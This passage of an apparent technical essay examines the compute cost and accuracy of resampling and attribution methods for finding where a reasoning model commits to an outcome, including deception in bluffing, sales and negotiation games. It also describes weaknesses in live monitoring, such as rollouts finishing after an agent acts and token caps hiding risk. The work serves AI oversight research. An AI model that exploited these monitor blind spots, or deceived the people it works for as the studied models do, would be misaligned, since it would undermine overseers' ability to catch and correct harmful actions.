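These list prices are only a basis for comparison. An outside customer could run the analysis only if the provider revealed the model's full reasoning and let the customer supply part of a trace for the model to continue. The developer doesn't face these restrictions and pays its own running costs, which are presumably lower than what it charges. Even so, the difference between $8 for a small open model and $610 or more for a frontier model helps explain why the research so far uses open models. At Fable 5.2's standard price, Merrill and Srivastava's 91.5 billion tokens would have cost about $3.7 million.

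### How long the agent would wait

Rollouts can run in parallel, so an overseer with enough hardware could finish a large analysis quickly. The minimum is the time for a single rollout, because a model writes tokens one at a time and extra chips do little to speed that up. At an assumed 50 to 100 tokens a second, an average rollout of 2,104 tokens takes 21 to 42 seconds.

A batch isn't complete until its slowest rollout ends, which can take much longer than the average. In one experiment, Bogdan and colleagues let their model write up to 16,384 tokens, and some responses still didn't reach an answer. A rollout of that length takes between 2.7 and 5.5 minutes. The overseer could shorten the wait by counting only the rollouts that finish within a minute, but this could bias the result because the long rollouts are probably the ones in which the model expresses uncertainty and backtracks.

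A little evidence suggests that the bias may be small. In the experiment with the 16,384-token limit, Bogdan and colleagues disabled about a quarter of the model's attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier text. They calculated accuracy both with unfinished responses counted as wrong and with them left out, and the results differed by only one or two percentage points. But these were complete answers to mathematics problems, and an agent that hesitates before a harmful action might behave differently.

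Resampling is also too slow to forecast a live agent's actions, because the rollouts run at the same speed as the agent. Suppose the agent has 1,000 tokens left to write before it acts, and a monitor starts 100 rollouts from that point. Each rollout also needs about 1,000 tokens, so the agent will act at about the same time as the average rollout finishes, and before the slower ones do.

One remedy is to make the agent pause after every sentence until the batch has finished. With an average wait of 21 to 42 seconds per sentence, a 144-sentence trace would take 50 to 100 minutes, compared with 42 to 84 seconds without the pauses. Slow rollouts would add to that time.

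Another option is to let the agent finish its reasoning and hold only the action. The delay is then short because most batches end at about the same time as the trace, but almost all 14,420 rollouts are running at once near the end. Running each rollout at 50 to 100 tokens a second would take roughly 700 to 1,400 GPUs of the kind Merrill and Srivastava used, for a single agent. Newer chips would reduce that number, but hardly enough for an operator to reserve that many for each agent.

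If the monitor uses fast mode and the agent runs at normal speed, the monitor's rollouts run 2.5 times as fast as the agent. A batch that starts halfway through the trace then finishes, on average, when the agent is 70 percent of the way through. That batch would generate about 210,000 tokens and cost about $17 at fast-mode prices, compared with 17 cents for the trace. It gives the outcome distribution at one point but doesn't show which sentence produced it, which might be enough for a monitor that only has to decide whether to intervene.

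### Whether cheaper tokens help

Prices are falling quickly, so a method that costs $1,200 now may soon be affordable. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold per year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

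*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which prices fell by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 per year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

But the 13-fold rate doesn't apply to resampling, because it depends on switching to whichever model reaches the same score most cheaply. In the science example, the 30-cent answers came from an early OpenAI reasoning model and the 0.04-cent answers from GPT-5.6 Luna. An overseer can't switch models, because the rollouts have to come from the model that wrote the trace. If a cheaper model continues the trace, the outcome distribution shows what that model would do.

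The overseer's costs depend on the price of one particular model, which falls much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models. Prices for the same models fell by only about 10 percent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52 percent a year, which is still far from 13-fold. The 52 percent estimate changes considerably when Zhu leaves out benchmarks whose questions may have been in the models' training data.

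If prices fell 13-fold a year, the $1,214 for one trace would drop to about $7 in two years. At Zhu's same-model rate, it would drop only to about $990. For a developer that monitors its own model, the decline may be somewhere between these, since better chips and software can lower its running costs without changing the posted price. Posted prices also respond to demand. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that token prices have fallen sharply in recent months and that this raises questions about the strength of the AI boom. A fall caused by weak demand would make resampling cheaper but would not reduce the compute it needs.

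If the monitored model's tokens become ten times cheaper, the trace and its analysis both cost a tenth as much, so the analysis still costs 7,200 times as much as the trace. An operator that spends a fixed share of its computing budget on monitoring therefore can't check a larger share of its traffic. Cheaper tokens do help an operator that compares the cost of a check with the damage it might prevent. An action that could destroy a company's database is just as harmful when tokens are cheap, so if their price falls far enough, a thorough check of the reasoning behind that action becomes worth paying for.

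More hardware doesn't solve the problem quickly either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would take almost six years to grow 7,200-fold, even if every new chip went to resampling and the agents' own workload didn't grow.

Meanwhile, traces may get longer. According to Zhu, the price per completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Longer traces raise the cost of resampling more than the cost of ordinary use, because resampling's cost grows with the square of the trace's length. If the price per token halves while traces double in length, a trace costs the same as before, but a full analysis of it costs twice as much. A 13-fold fall in price would be cancelled out if traces became 3.6 times as long.

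## Experiments with fewer, better placed and shorter rollouts

Cheaper tokens don't change the overhead ratio, so the only way to lower it is to generate fewer tokens per trace. A researcher can run fewer rollouts at each sentence, cut them off early, or resample at only a few sentences. Each of these loses information, and experiments so far show roughly how much.

### How many rollouts a rate needs

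Suppose a fraction p of the rollouts a model could produce from a prefix would end in some outcome, such as a lie. A sample of R rollouts estimates p with a standard error, or typical chance error, of

√( p(1 − p) / R )

The error is largest when p is one half, where it is 0.05 for 100 rollouts, 0.07 for 50, 0.16 for 10 and 0.22 for 5. It shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many.

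The effect of a sentence is a difference between two rates, each with its own error. With 100 rollouts for each rate, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07, which is tolerable for a single sentence chosen in advance. But if the rates are near one half, someone who searches a trace of 144 sentences for the largest jump will usually find one of about 0.2 by chance, even if no sentence matters.

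Merrill and Srivastava measured how much accuracy was lost with smaller samples. They took 100 short deceptive traces from their bluffing game, ran 100 continuations at every sentence, and checked how well random subsets of those continuations reproduced the full result. The last column shows how often a subset placed a jump of at least 0.3 within one sentence of its position in the full data.

| Rollouts per sentence | Average error | Sentences with an error below 0.10 | Large jumps recovered |
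|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 60% | 74% |
| 25 | 0.058 | 81% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.033 | 96% | 94% |

The bottom row somewhat understates the error, because a subset of 50 makes up half of the 100 rollouts it is compared with, and the two therefore share much of their chance error. The average error against the true rates would be closer to 0.047. The correction is tiny for subsets of ten.

Ten rollouts find about three quarters of the large jumps with a tenth of the compute. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants to know where models usually commit to deception, since the missed cases mostly average out over many traces. It is much riskier for an overseer who has to make a decision from a single trace.

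Rare outcomes are harder to measure. If 100 rollouts from a prefix contain no harmful action, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, because at that rate about one in twenty sets of 100 rollouts would contain none. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand outcome at least once, an overseer needs about 3,000 rollouts. At the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study, that is 6.3 million tokens for a single position, or 1,500 times the length of the original trace. For an event with a probability near 1 in 100,000, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that around a million samples are needed.

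Importance sampling is one way to reduce the number of samples needed. It draws samples from an altered version of the model that produces the rare outcome more often, then weights each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work that made the altered version by steering the model's internal activity in an unsafe direction. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 samples of this kind gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones for most queries in a benchmark of harmful requests.

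The tenfold saving may not carry over to long reasoning. The weight of a sample is a product of one ratio per token, so over several thousand tokens a few samples can end up with nearly all the weight. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* avoids this by sampling from the unaltered model and shifting the budget between unfinished texts as the model writes them. But a method like this needs a running measure of how close an unfinished text is to the bad outcome. The paper tested it on the generation of toxic stories, where such a measure is fairly obvious. Finding one for an agent that might be about to mislead its employer is most of the difficulty.

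### Borrowing from neighboring sentences

Where the outcome distribution barely changes from one sentence to the next, 100 rollouts at sentence 40 add little to 100 rollouts at sentence 39. *Forking Fast* uses this redundancy to reduce compute. The earlier method, from Bigelow and colleagues' *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, treated every position separately. It took 30 samples for each plausible next token and used about a million tokens to analyse one answer from GPT-3.5.

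The newer method depends on the finding that most of the jaggedness in the curves is sampling noise. To test this, Bigelow and colleagues split the 1,000 rollouts per position into separate groups and compared the groups' outcome distributions. The differences shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√R, where R is the number of rollouts in each group. They also stayed within about 2 percent of the differences expected from multinomial sampling, such as repeated rolls of a loaded die.

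Their procedure then estimates the curve from a small number of rollouts:

1. A change-point algorithm divides the trace into segments. It adds a boundary only where splitting the counts improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty.
2. Within each segment, the procedure pools the counts from neighboring positions and gives nearer ones more weight. It never pools across a boundary, so a sharp change should stay sharp.
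3. Cross-validation picks the settings, such as the size of the penalty and the width of the pooling. With 20 rollouts per position, for example, the procedure fits the model to 16 and tests it on the other 4, and repeats this with a different four held out each time.

They compared the smoothed curves with curves from 200 rollouts per position. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of one outcome distribution that would have to move to turn it into the other. When they resampled a reasoning model at every sentence, smoothing multiplied the effective number of rollouts by 4.9 at 5 rollouts per sentence, by 3.1 at 30 and by 1.1 at 100.

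In the example of a 4,208-token trace with an overhead ratio of 7,200, using 5 rollouts per sentence would lower the ratio to 360, and using 30 would lower it to 2,160. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard output price, the analysis would cost about $61 or $364 instead of $1,214. Thirty smoothed rollouts are about as accurate as 93 raw ones, so using 30 would cut the cost by a factor of about three while keeping roughly the accuracy that Bogdan and colleagues had. Using 5 would cut the cost by a factor of twenty, but the accuracy would be that of about 25 raw rollouts.

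These multipliers are also averages over whole traces, and most of a trace is flat. When Bigelow and colleagues removed the change-point step and pooled everything, they kept 93 to 96 percent of the average improvement, even though this blurred the forks. In one example, where rollouts stopped reaching an answer at the fork, the error rose from 0.009 to 0.272. A good average score is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at the places an overseer cares about.

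Near the forks, smoothing helped when the threshold for counting a change as a fork was 0.10. It gave no advantage at 0.15, and at 0.20, which 21 questions reached, the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw data. Bigelow and colleagues put the gain at about 15-fold within segments and about fourfold without losing accuracy in identifying forking points, but the fourfold figure looks too high for the largest forks.

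The uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. On the questions used for development, the 90 percent intervals contained the true value only 48 to 64 percent of the time, and the paper recommends using the point estimates alone. An overseer deciding whether to stop an agent would want to know how far off the estimate could be. The evidence also comes from two 8-billion-parameter models answering short multiple-choice questions, and Bigelow and colleagues developed the procedure on just two questions. Longer traces might have longer flat stretches to pool over, or they might drift more.

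Live monitoring is also harder than analyzing a stored trace, where almost every sentence has neighbors on both sides. A live monitor has only the earlier sentences, so when the measured rate jumps at the newest one, nobody can tell a fork from noise until the agent has written a few more, and by then it may have acted.

### Cutting rollouts short

Capping the length of each rollout saves tokens, but a rollout that hits the cap has no outcome yet. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the average rollout in the 4,208-token example would shrink from 2,104 tokens to about 900. In a 64,000-token trace, it would shrink from 32,000 to about 1,000. If a researcher counts the capped rollouts as failures, the curve will measure how often the model succeeds within the cap.

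In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested two small open models on 89 mathematics problems, giving 178 model-problem pairs. For each pair, Bulut generated one long trace, cut it at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens, and ran four continuations from each cut, with a cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens. Bulut defined a breakthrough as the first cut from which at least three of the four continuations succeeded, provided that at least three also succeeded from the next cut.

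In some traces, what looked like a clear breakthrough halfway through was the point where the rest of the solution began to fit under the token cap. When Bulut raised the cap to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from a prefix of only 16 tokens.

To separate the two explanations, Bulut added a restart control, in which the model attempts the problem from scratch with as many tokens as the prefix and its continuation use together. For example, a continuation from token 3,000 with a limit of 1,024 tokens is compared with a fresh attempt limited to 4,024. A prefix counts as valuable in itself only if continuing from it succeeds at least 50 percentage points more often than restarting. Of 178 cases, three met that threshold, but only one passed, because the model already solved the other two problems from scratch with 4,096 tokens.

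A later breakthrough was a real possibility in only 51 of the 178 cases, so one in 178 is less damning than it sounds. In 84 of the other cases the model failed to solve the problem by Bulut's criteria, and in 43 it could do so from the first 16 tokens. In 37 of the 51, a restart with 4,096 tokens was enough. The margin is also demanding. In the nine cases with exactly matched budgets, continuing the trace beat restarting every time, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. The earlier reasoning did help, mostly by letting the model reach the same success rate with fewer tokens.

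This does not overturn the results of Bogdan and colleagues. A sentence can change the odds in a particular trace even if the model could have solved the problem by starting over, and counterfactual importance measures that change. Two neighboring prefixes also have almost the same amount of work left, so a cap would affect both batches nearly equally. But a cap could mislead when a sentence switches the model to a shorter method. If the cap is tight, "let's just convert to decimal" could seem essential to reaching the right answer, even though the slower method would also have reached it without the cap.

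For agents, the distortion could hide a risk until shortly before the action. Suppose an agent deletes a folder in 20 percent of its rollouts, about 3,000 tokens after they start. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, almost none of the rollouts reach the deletion, so the measured risk is close to zero. It then climbs to 20 percent as the agent approaches the action, even though the agent's plans haven't changed. Counting unfinished rollouts as a separate outcome would at least show how many were cut off before their outcome was known. Bulut's restart control, which makes four attempts at each of four budgets, uses at most about 61,000 tokens per problem, or 0.2 percent of the tokens needed for a full analysis of the example trace.

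### Searching for the turning point

An investigator who only wants to find the largest jump can skip most of the trace. Merrill and Srivastava did this at scale, in five situations where the outcome of each rollout could be labeled automatically:

| Situation | What counts as deception |
|---|---|
| A card game in which players lay cards face down and announce their rank | At least one card does not match the announced rank |
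| A guide who sees a whole maze directs an explorer and earns money per instruction | The recommended move is not on a shortest path |
| An adviser on commission recommends investments | The adviser picks the product with the highest commission and the worst prospects for the client |
| A seller answers questions about a used car | The seller hides or plays down a known defect |
| A candidate negotiates a job offer | The candidate claims a better competing offer than the real one |

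Automatic labels are needed here because no human could judge 94 million continuations, but they are crude in places. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that the maze rule labels a guide who makes an honest mistake as a deceiver.

Their search starts from a finished trace that ended in deception and runs 50 rollouts from a prefix near the middle. If more than half of them end in deception, it moves to an earlier prefix, and otherwise to a later one, until it finds the first point where deception becomes more likely than not. It then does eight rounds of refinement. Each round runs 50 more rollouts from the point halfway between the two neighboring tested points with the largest rise in the deception rate.

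For a trace of 55 sentences, the binary search takes about six steps, and the refinements bring the total to 14. This matches the data, which average 14 to 15 tested points in traces of 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model. The saving grows with length, because doubling a trace's length adds only one step. For the 144-sentence example, the search would take about 15 points and 750 rollouts, an overhead ratio of about 375. For a trace of 64,000 tokens, the ratio would be only about 475.

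The search needs a known bad outcome to work back from, so it suits investigations. If a company discovers that its agent lied to a customer, it can search the trace for where things went wrong. A monitor on a live agent has neither a finished trace nor a known outcome, so it could only test the latest prefix as the agent runs.

Many traces also have no sharp turning point. Merrill and Srivastava counted a rise of more than 0.3 at one sentence as a commitment to deceive, a threshold of about three standard errors with 50 rollouts per point. Between 16 and 58 percent of deceptive traces contained such a rise, depending on the model, and the share was below half for three of the four models. In *Forking Paths*, the share of GPT-3.5's answers with a detectable change point ranged from none for simple coin-flip puzzles to 63 percent for a task that joins the last letters of names. An investigator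 who searches an arbitrary trace should expect to find no turning point fairly often, either because the change was gradual or because the search missed it.

When the search found a jump, people could usually see it too. Merrill and Srivastava asked five crowd workers per trace to mark the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. In about a third of responses, the worker answered that no decision was clear yet. But when workers chose a sentence, the majority choice matched the search's 96.8 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the search finds something real, but it also suggests that for the sharpest commitments in these games, a reader could have found the sentence without the 730 rollouts.

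The final estimate of a jump's size will tend to be too high, because the refinement rounds go wherever the measured rise is largest, and chance errors contribute to that rise. Running a fresh batch on each side of the chosen sentence would correct this but take another 100 rollouts.

### When the success rate stays in the middle

Binary search over rollouts comes from work on training data for mathematics. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to find the first wrong step in a solution. The method cuts the solution in the middle and runs k rollouts from there. If any rollout reaches the right answer, the first half is assumed to be sound and the search continues in the second half; otherwise it continues in the first. For a solution with M steps, this takes on the order of k × log M rollouts instead of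 k × M, which made it possible to label 1.5 million steps.

Luo and colleagues state that this assumes no false positives or negatives, so a sound prefix must produce at least one right answer and a flawed one must produce none.

Bulut's data suggest that many prefixes and problems are not so clear-cut. Bulut took 148 cases in which one, two or three of the first four attempts had succeeded and ran four more attempts on each. After eight attempts, 55 cases had at most two successes, 38 had at least six, and the other 55 had three to five. Some cases were bound to stay in the middle because Bulut had selected them for their mixed results. But the four new attempts, which played no part in the selection, included both successes and failures in 58 percent of cases.

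If a model succeeds 40 percent of the time from a given prefix, four rollouts will all fail 13 percent of the time, and the search will then move into the wrong half and stay there. Merrill and Srivastava's 50 rollouts make such errors much rarer, except when the true rate is near their cutoff of one half. If the true rate of deception is 45 percent, the measured rate will be above half about one time in five. Their refinement rounds offer some protection, because the search can return to any interval between tested points where the measured rate shows a large rise.

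The persistent middle band doesn't quite undermine the whole picture of a single crossing from one state to the other, though Bulut argues that it does. A rate can stay at 45 percent for a long time and never reverse, in which case the search is noisy but sound in principle. Reversals would be more serious, and the problem about 66666₁₆ has one, where the share of right answers fell before it jumped at sentence 13. If the search tests one point before the fall and another after the recovery, it could find two similar rates and never test any point between them.

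### Combining the savings

The search can't simply multiply its savings by using 5 smoothed rollouts at each point instead of 50, because smoothing gets its extra accuracy from close neighbors, which the search skips to save compute. When Bigelow and colleagues resampled a non-reasoning model with 5 rollouts per point, smoothing multiplied the effective sample size by 22 if they tested every token, but only by 5 if they tested every fourth token. Wider gaps reduced accuracy most around forks, where accuracy matters most. With 30 rollouts per point, the error there more than doubled as the spacing went from 4 tokens to 16, and at wider spacings the procedure effectively missed the fork.

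The table compares the two methods for traces of different lengths, assuming the average rollout is half as long as the trace.

| Method | Rollouts for 4,208 tokens | Overhead ratio for 4,208 tokens | Overhead ratio for 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rollouts at every sentence | 14,400 | 7,200 | 110,000 |
| 30 at every sentence, smoothed | 4,320 | 2,160 | 33,000 |
| 5 at every sentence, smoothed | 720 | 360 | 5,500 |
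| Search with 50 per tested point | 750 | 375 | 475 |

For the shorter trace, smoothing and the search use the least compute, and about the same amount. Smoothing gives a rough curve for the whole trace and doesn't require a known ending. The search gives a fairly precise estimate of one jump, but it is slow because each batch has to finish before the next can start. Fifteen batches at 21 to 42 seconds each take 5 to 10 minutes, even with unlimited hardware. The smoothed rollouts from a stored trace can all run at once.

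It would be sensible to run 5 smoothed rollouts at every sentence first, and then 50 at each of perhaps six places where the rough curve seems to move. That comes to about 1,020 rollouts, an overhead ratio of 510. Bigelow and colleagues propose a similar approach as a next step, drawing on the statistical theory of experimental design. The first pass would be the weak point, because smoothing has shown no advantage at the largest forks.

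### Using a cheaper signal to place rollouts

A first pass doesn't have to use rollouts. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) addresses a similar constraint in reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a model by branching its solutions and comparing their outcomes. Each branch uses tokens, so the developer can run only a few per solution and wants to start them where the outcome is still uncertain.

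The method uses forced answering to choose where to branch. At up to 16 line breaks in a solution, it appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the model's probabilities for the next token. It then branches just before the step that changes those probabilities most. Choosing the branch point this way adds about 1 percent to the compute of a training step in mathematics and less than 5 percent in programming. The branches still run to the end.

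To validate the choice of places, the paper estimated success rates from 16 rollouts at each of up to 128 line breaks, for four models. In one trace, the ten places chosen by forced answers captured 1.56 of the total movement in the success rate, against 0.44 for the ten places where the model was most uncertain about its next word. Six of those uncertain places lay in a stretch where the answer was already settled, so a model can be very unsure how to phrase something without doubting its answer. Across the whole test, choosing places by next-word uncertainty did about as well as picking line breaks blindly.

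That negative result is probably the more useful one for oversight, since next-word uncertainty takes no extra compute to record and would otherwise be an obvious guide. The advantage of forced answers is less certain. On graduate-level science questions, methods based on the model's changing answer had errors of 5.94 to 5.99, compared with 6.04 for GPT-5.5, which read the trace and rated each step. The difference is under 2 percent, and the curves used to measure the errors are noisy at 16 rollouts per point.

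Forced answers also miss turning points like sentence 13 in the 66666₁₆ problem. A poorly placed branch wastes a little compute in training, but an overseer who relied on the same signal might never resample the decisive sentence.

The number of rollouts can also vary from one point in the reasoning to another. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, start with 6 rollouts per step of a mathematical solution and add more, up to 32, only while the estimated success rate remains uncertain. Earlier methods used a fixed 16. Varying the number is efficient because, by the standard error formula, a success rate near 0 or 1 needs fewer rollouts than one near one half for the same precision.

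The same rule would be dangerous if the outcome were a harmful action. The procedure would move on after six harmless rollouts, even though that result is compatible with a true rate of harmful actions of up to 39 percent. Someone looking for rare harm would have to do nearly the opposite and keep sampling where no harmful action has appeared yet.

### One rollout per sentence, across many traces

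Macar and colleagues went furthest in reducing rollouts per sentence when they studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate. They used eight prompts to which the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. Each prompt described a job in information technology and contained a résumé. They varied only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. For each combination of résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and then resampled once from every sentence.

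One rollout says almost nothing about one sentence. But the 500 traces repeat themselves a great deal, so Macar and colleagues sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the rate of yes answers when the model writes one of its sentences:

effect(C) = average over sentences s in C of [ P(yes | trace up to and including s) − P(yes | trace up to just before s) ]

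With single rollouts, each difference in brackets can only be −1, 0 or 1. But if the sentences are roughly independent, averaging over 1,000 of them reduces the standard error to about 0.02, which is smaller than 100 rollouts on each side of a single sentence would give.

The clusters had fairly consistent effects. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified because a previous job was more senior pushed strongly toward a rejection. Irrelevant strengths, such as being bilingual, also often counted against the candidate. Noting which sentences tend to precede a rejection would not have revealed these effects. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99 percent of the time, but its causal effect is tiny because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer.

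The analysis also helped to explain a bias that is almost never mentioned in the traces. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to shift the decision in the direction of the known bias, although the correlation was modest, at 0.25. A separate regression, which did not use resampling, attributed on average 77.5 percent of the names' effect to which kinds of sentences appeared. So the names seem to act mainly by changing which topics appear in the reasoning, and a reader of any one trace would see only an ordinary remark about seniority.

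Analysing a particular trace still takes a lot of compute. If the traces were as long as those of Bogdan and colleagues, one rollout per sentence across 500 of them would take about 150 million tokens, five times as much as 100 rollouts at every sentence of a single trace. That compute provides information about the prompt rather than about one trace. A company that screens thousands of candidates for the same job with the same instructions could run the analysis once to find out which considerations drive the decisions, spreading the compute over every candidate. Pooling would help much less with a coding agent that works through a different set of files each time, because its sentences about one bug have few counterparts in its traces about another.

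## Estimating importance without generating new text

Researchers can also save compute by generating no rollouts. They can delete a sentence from a finished trace, run the model on the remaining text, and measure how much less probable the later text becomes.

Reading text takes less chip time than writing it because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. The chip then fetches the model's weights from memory once for thousands of tokens. The arithmetic per token is about the same, but the chip spends far less time waiting for memory. Batching rollouts gives some of the same benefit, but each fetch then serves only dozens of tokens.

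Rereading a 4,208-token trace 144 times, each time with a different sentence removed, means reading about 0.6 million tokens, whereas a full resampling analysis generates 30 million. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, the rereading costs about $4.85 and the resampling $1,214. Prefix caching would roughly halve the $4.85, because the text before the removed sentence doesn't change.

The total still grows with the square of the trace's length. A 64,000-token trace would require reading about 140 million tokens, though removing whole paragraphs instead of sentences would reduce that. The forward passes don't depend on each other, so with enough hardware they could finish in about the time one takes, probably a second or less for the shorter trace. That is fast enough for blocking monitoring, if the scores are useful to an overseer.

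### Removing one unit at a time

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a method of this kind called AttriCoT. They divide the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into units, such as sentences or paragraphs, and then take three steps:

1. They remove one unit, leave everything else in place, and repeat this for every unit.
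2. They run a forward pass over each shortened text and record the log probability of every later unit, averaged over its tokens.
3. For each unit *t*, they fit a linear model that predicts its log probability from which earlier units are present:

log P(unit *t*) ≈ c + Σ β(*j*, *t*) × present(*j*)

Here present(*j*) is 1 if the earlier unit *j* is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and c is a constant. The coefficient β(*j*, *t*) is the influence of unit *j* on unit *t*. Each forward pass gives probabilities for all the later units, so one set of passes is enough to estimate a whole matrix of influences.

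In the default version, fitting the model is just subtraction, because the equation has one unknown for each earlier unit plus the constant, and the removals provide the same number of distinct observations. The influence of *j* on *t* is the log probability of *t* with *j* present minus its log probability with *j* missing. In an invented example, the average log probability of the tokens in "6×65536=393216" falls from −0.1 to −0.9 when the sentence that contains the calculation of 65,536 is missing. The influence is 0.8, which means that a typical token became less than half as likely.

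The linear model contributes more when the data include removals of two units at once. Wei and colleagues tried this with twice as many forward passes, but their score rose by less than 1 percent on the dataset they studied most closely.

### What the test measured

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on five datasets and four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They scored it by the area under a perturbation curve. For each target unit, they ranked the earlier units by influence, removed the top one, then the top two, and so on up to a fifth of them, and plotted how far the target's log probability fell. A good ranking makes it fall quickly.

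Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with two alternatives. Sentence masking, from *Thought Anchors*, also removes one sentence at a time, but it measures how far the probabilities of all possible tokens shift at each later position. In the prompting method, a language model reads the text and lists the earlier units that mattered most. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they report gains of up to 15–30 percent over masking and 70–165 percent over prompting across models.

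Those figures depend on which version of each alternative is the baseline. The table uses the best-scoring version for each model and shows the range across the four models.

| Dataset | Gain over masking | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 3 to 19% | 41 to 131% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 10 to 17% | 46 to 87% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 fields) | 9 to 16% | 48 to 114% |
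| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 12 to 21% | 40 to 118% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0 to 4% | 31 to 107% |

The comparison with masking favors AttriCoT, because the curve measures the same quantity AttriCoT uses to rank units. AttriCoT ranks first the unit whose removal lowers the target's log probability most, so no other method can beat it at the first point on the curve. The test does show that rankings from single removals still work when many units are missing, which wasn't guaranteed, but Wei and colleagues ran no rollouts, so they couldn't check whether the rankings match the results of resampling.

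Prompting a model to pick out the passages that a later step depended on worked less well than AttriCoT. Even GPT-OSS 120B, which is much larger than the models under study, did this poorly. Reading the trace is a weak substitute for intervening on it, even when the intervention only deletes text.

Wei and colleagues also tried using only one full forward pass. They switched off attention to a unit in one layer and used a small part of the model to estimate the effect on the output. On GSM8K, this method's scores were only 35 to 51 percent of AttriCoT's, and they didn't develop it further.

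### Measures based on attention

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures that take little compute, both based on attention. For each token, every attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far. These weights sum to one and determine how much information the head takes from each one.

Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads. To find these heads, they averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four later. They then calculated the kurtosis of each head's averages, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. Heads that scored high on one half of the problems tended to score high on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favor the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the average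 for randomly chosen heads was already 0.45.

These heads seem to matter for reasoning. When Bogdan and colleagues disabled the 512 most concentrated of the model's 1,920 heads, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 64 to 28 percent. Disabling 512 other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37 percent. *ATTNPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two smaller models, where some heads in the middle and late layers attend to essential steps and not to redundant ones while the model writes its final solution.

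A sentence's receiver-head score is the attention it gets from the most concentrated heads. Like counterfactual importance, which is measured by resampling, it is high for planning and backtracking sentences and low for computations. But the two measures agree only weakly on individual sentences. Their average rank correlation over 20 traces was 0.22, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. At that correlation, guessing that the higher-scoring of two random sentences had more influence would be right about 57 percent of the time.

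That correlation concerns a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the final answer, so it doesn't show how well receiver heads would find the sentences that determine an outcome. The score also depends on a sentence's position. Attention late in a trace is spread over more preceding sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences, but their closeness to the text that follows raises them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but they didn't fully correct for it.

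Receiver heads have the advantage of needing no extra forward pass. An operator only has to save the attention weights while the model generates text, though efficient software normally discards them.

The other measure, attention suppression, is closer to an experiment. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. Like AttriCoT, this takes one forward pass per sentence. The results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the sentence-to-sentence effects from resampling, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34.

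Suppression and resampling probably agree better at short range because indirect effects have less room to build up. Suppression is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also captures indirect effects, such as when a plan leads to a calculation that leads to an answer. AttriCoT's influences also fall steeply over the first few steps and then level off into a long tail.

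### Two different questions

Wei and colleagues distinguish local causation, within one specific trace, from causal effects on the distribution of possible traces. A local method holds the later text fixed and measures how much an earlier sentence supports it. Resampling lets the later text change and measures what would have happened if the earlier sentence had been different. The two methods can therefore give different results even if both work perfectly.

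For example, in the problem about the number of bits in 66666₁₆, sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal, and resampling identifies it as the turning point. But sentence 14 reads "Let's try that approach to cross-verify", and sentence 15 begins "So, to convert 66666₁₆ to decimal". If a researcher deletes only sentence 13, the model can still infer from sentence 15 what to do, and the calculations that follow remain easy to predict. A removal method would probably give sentence 13 little credit for them.

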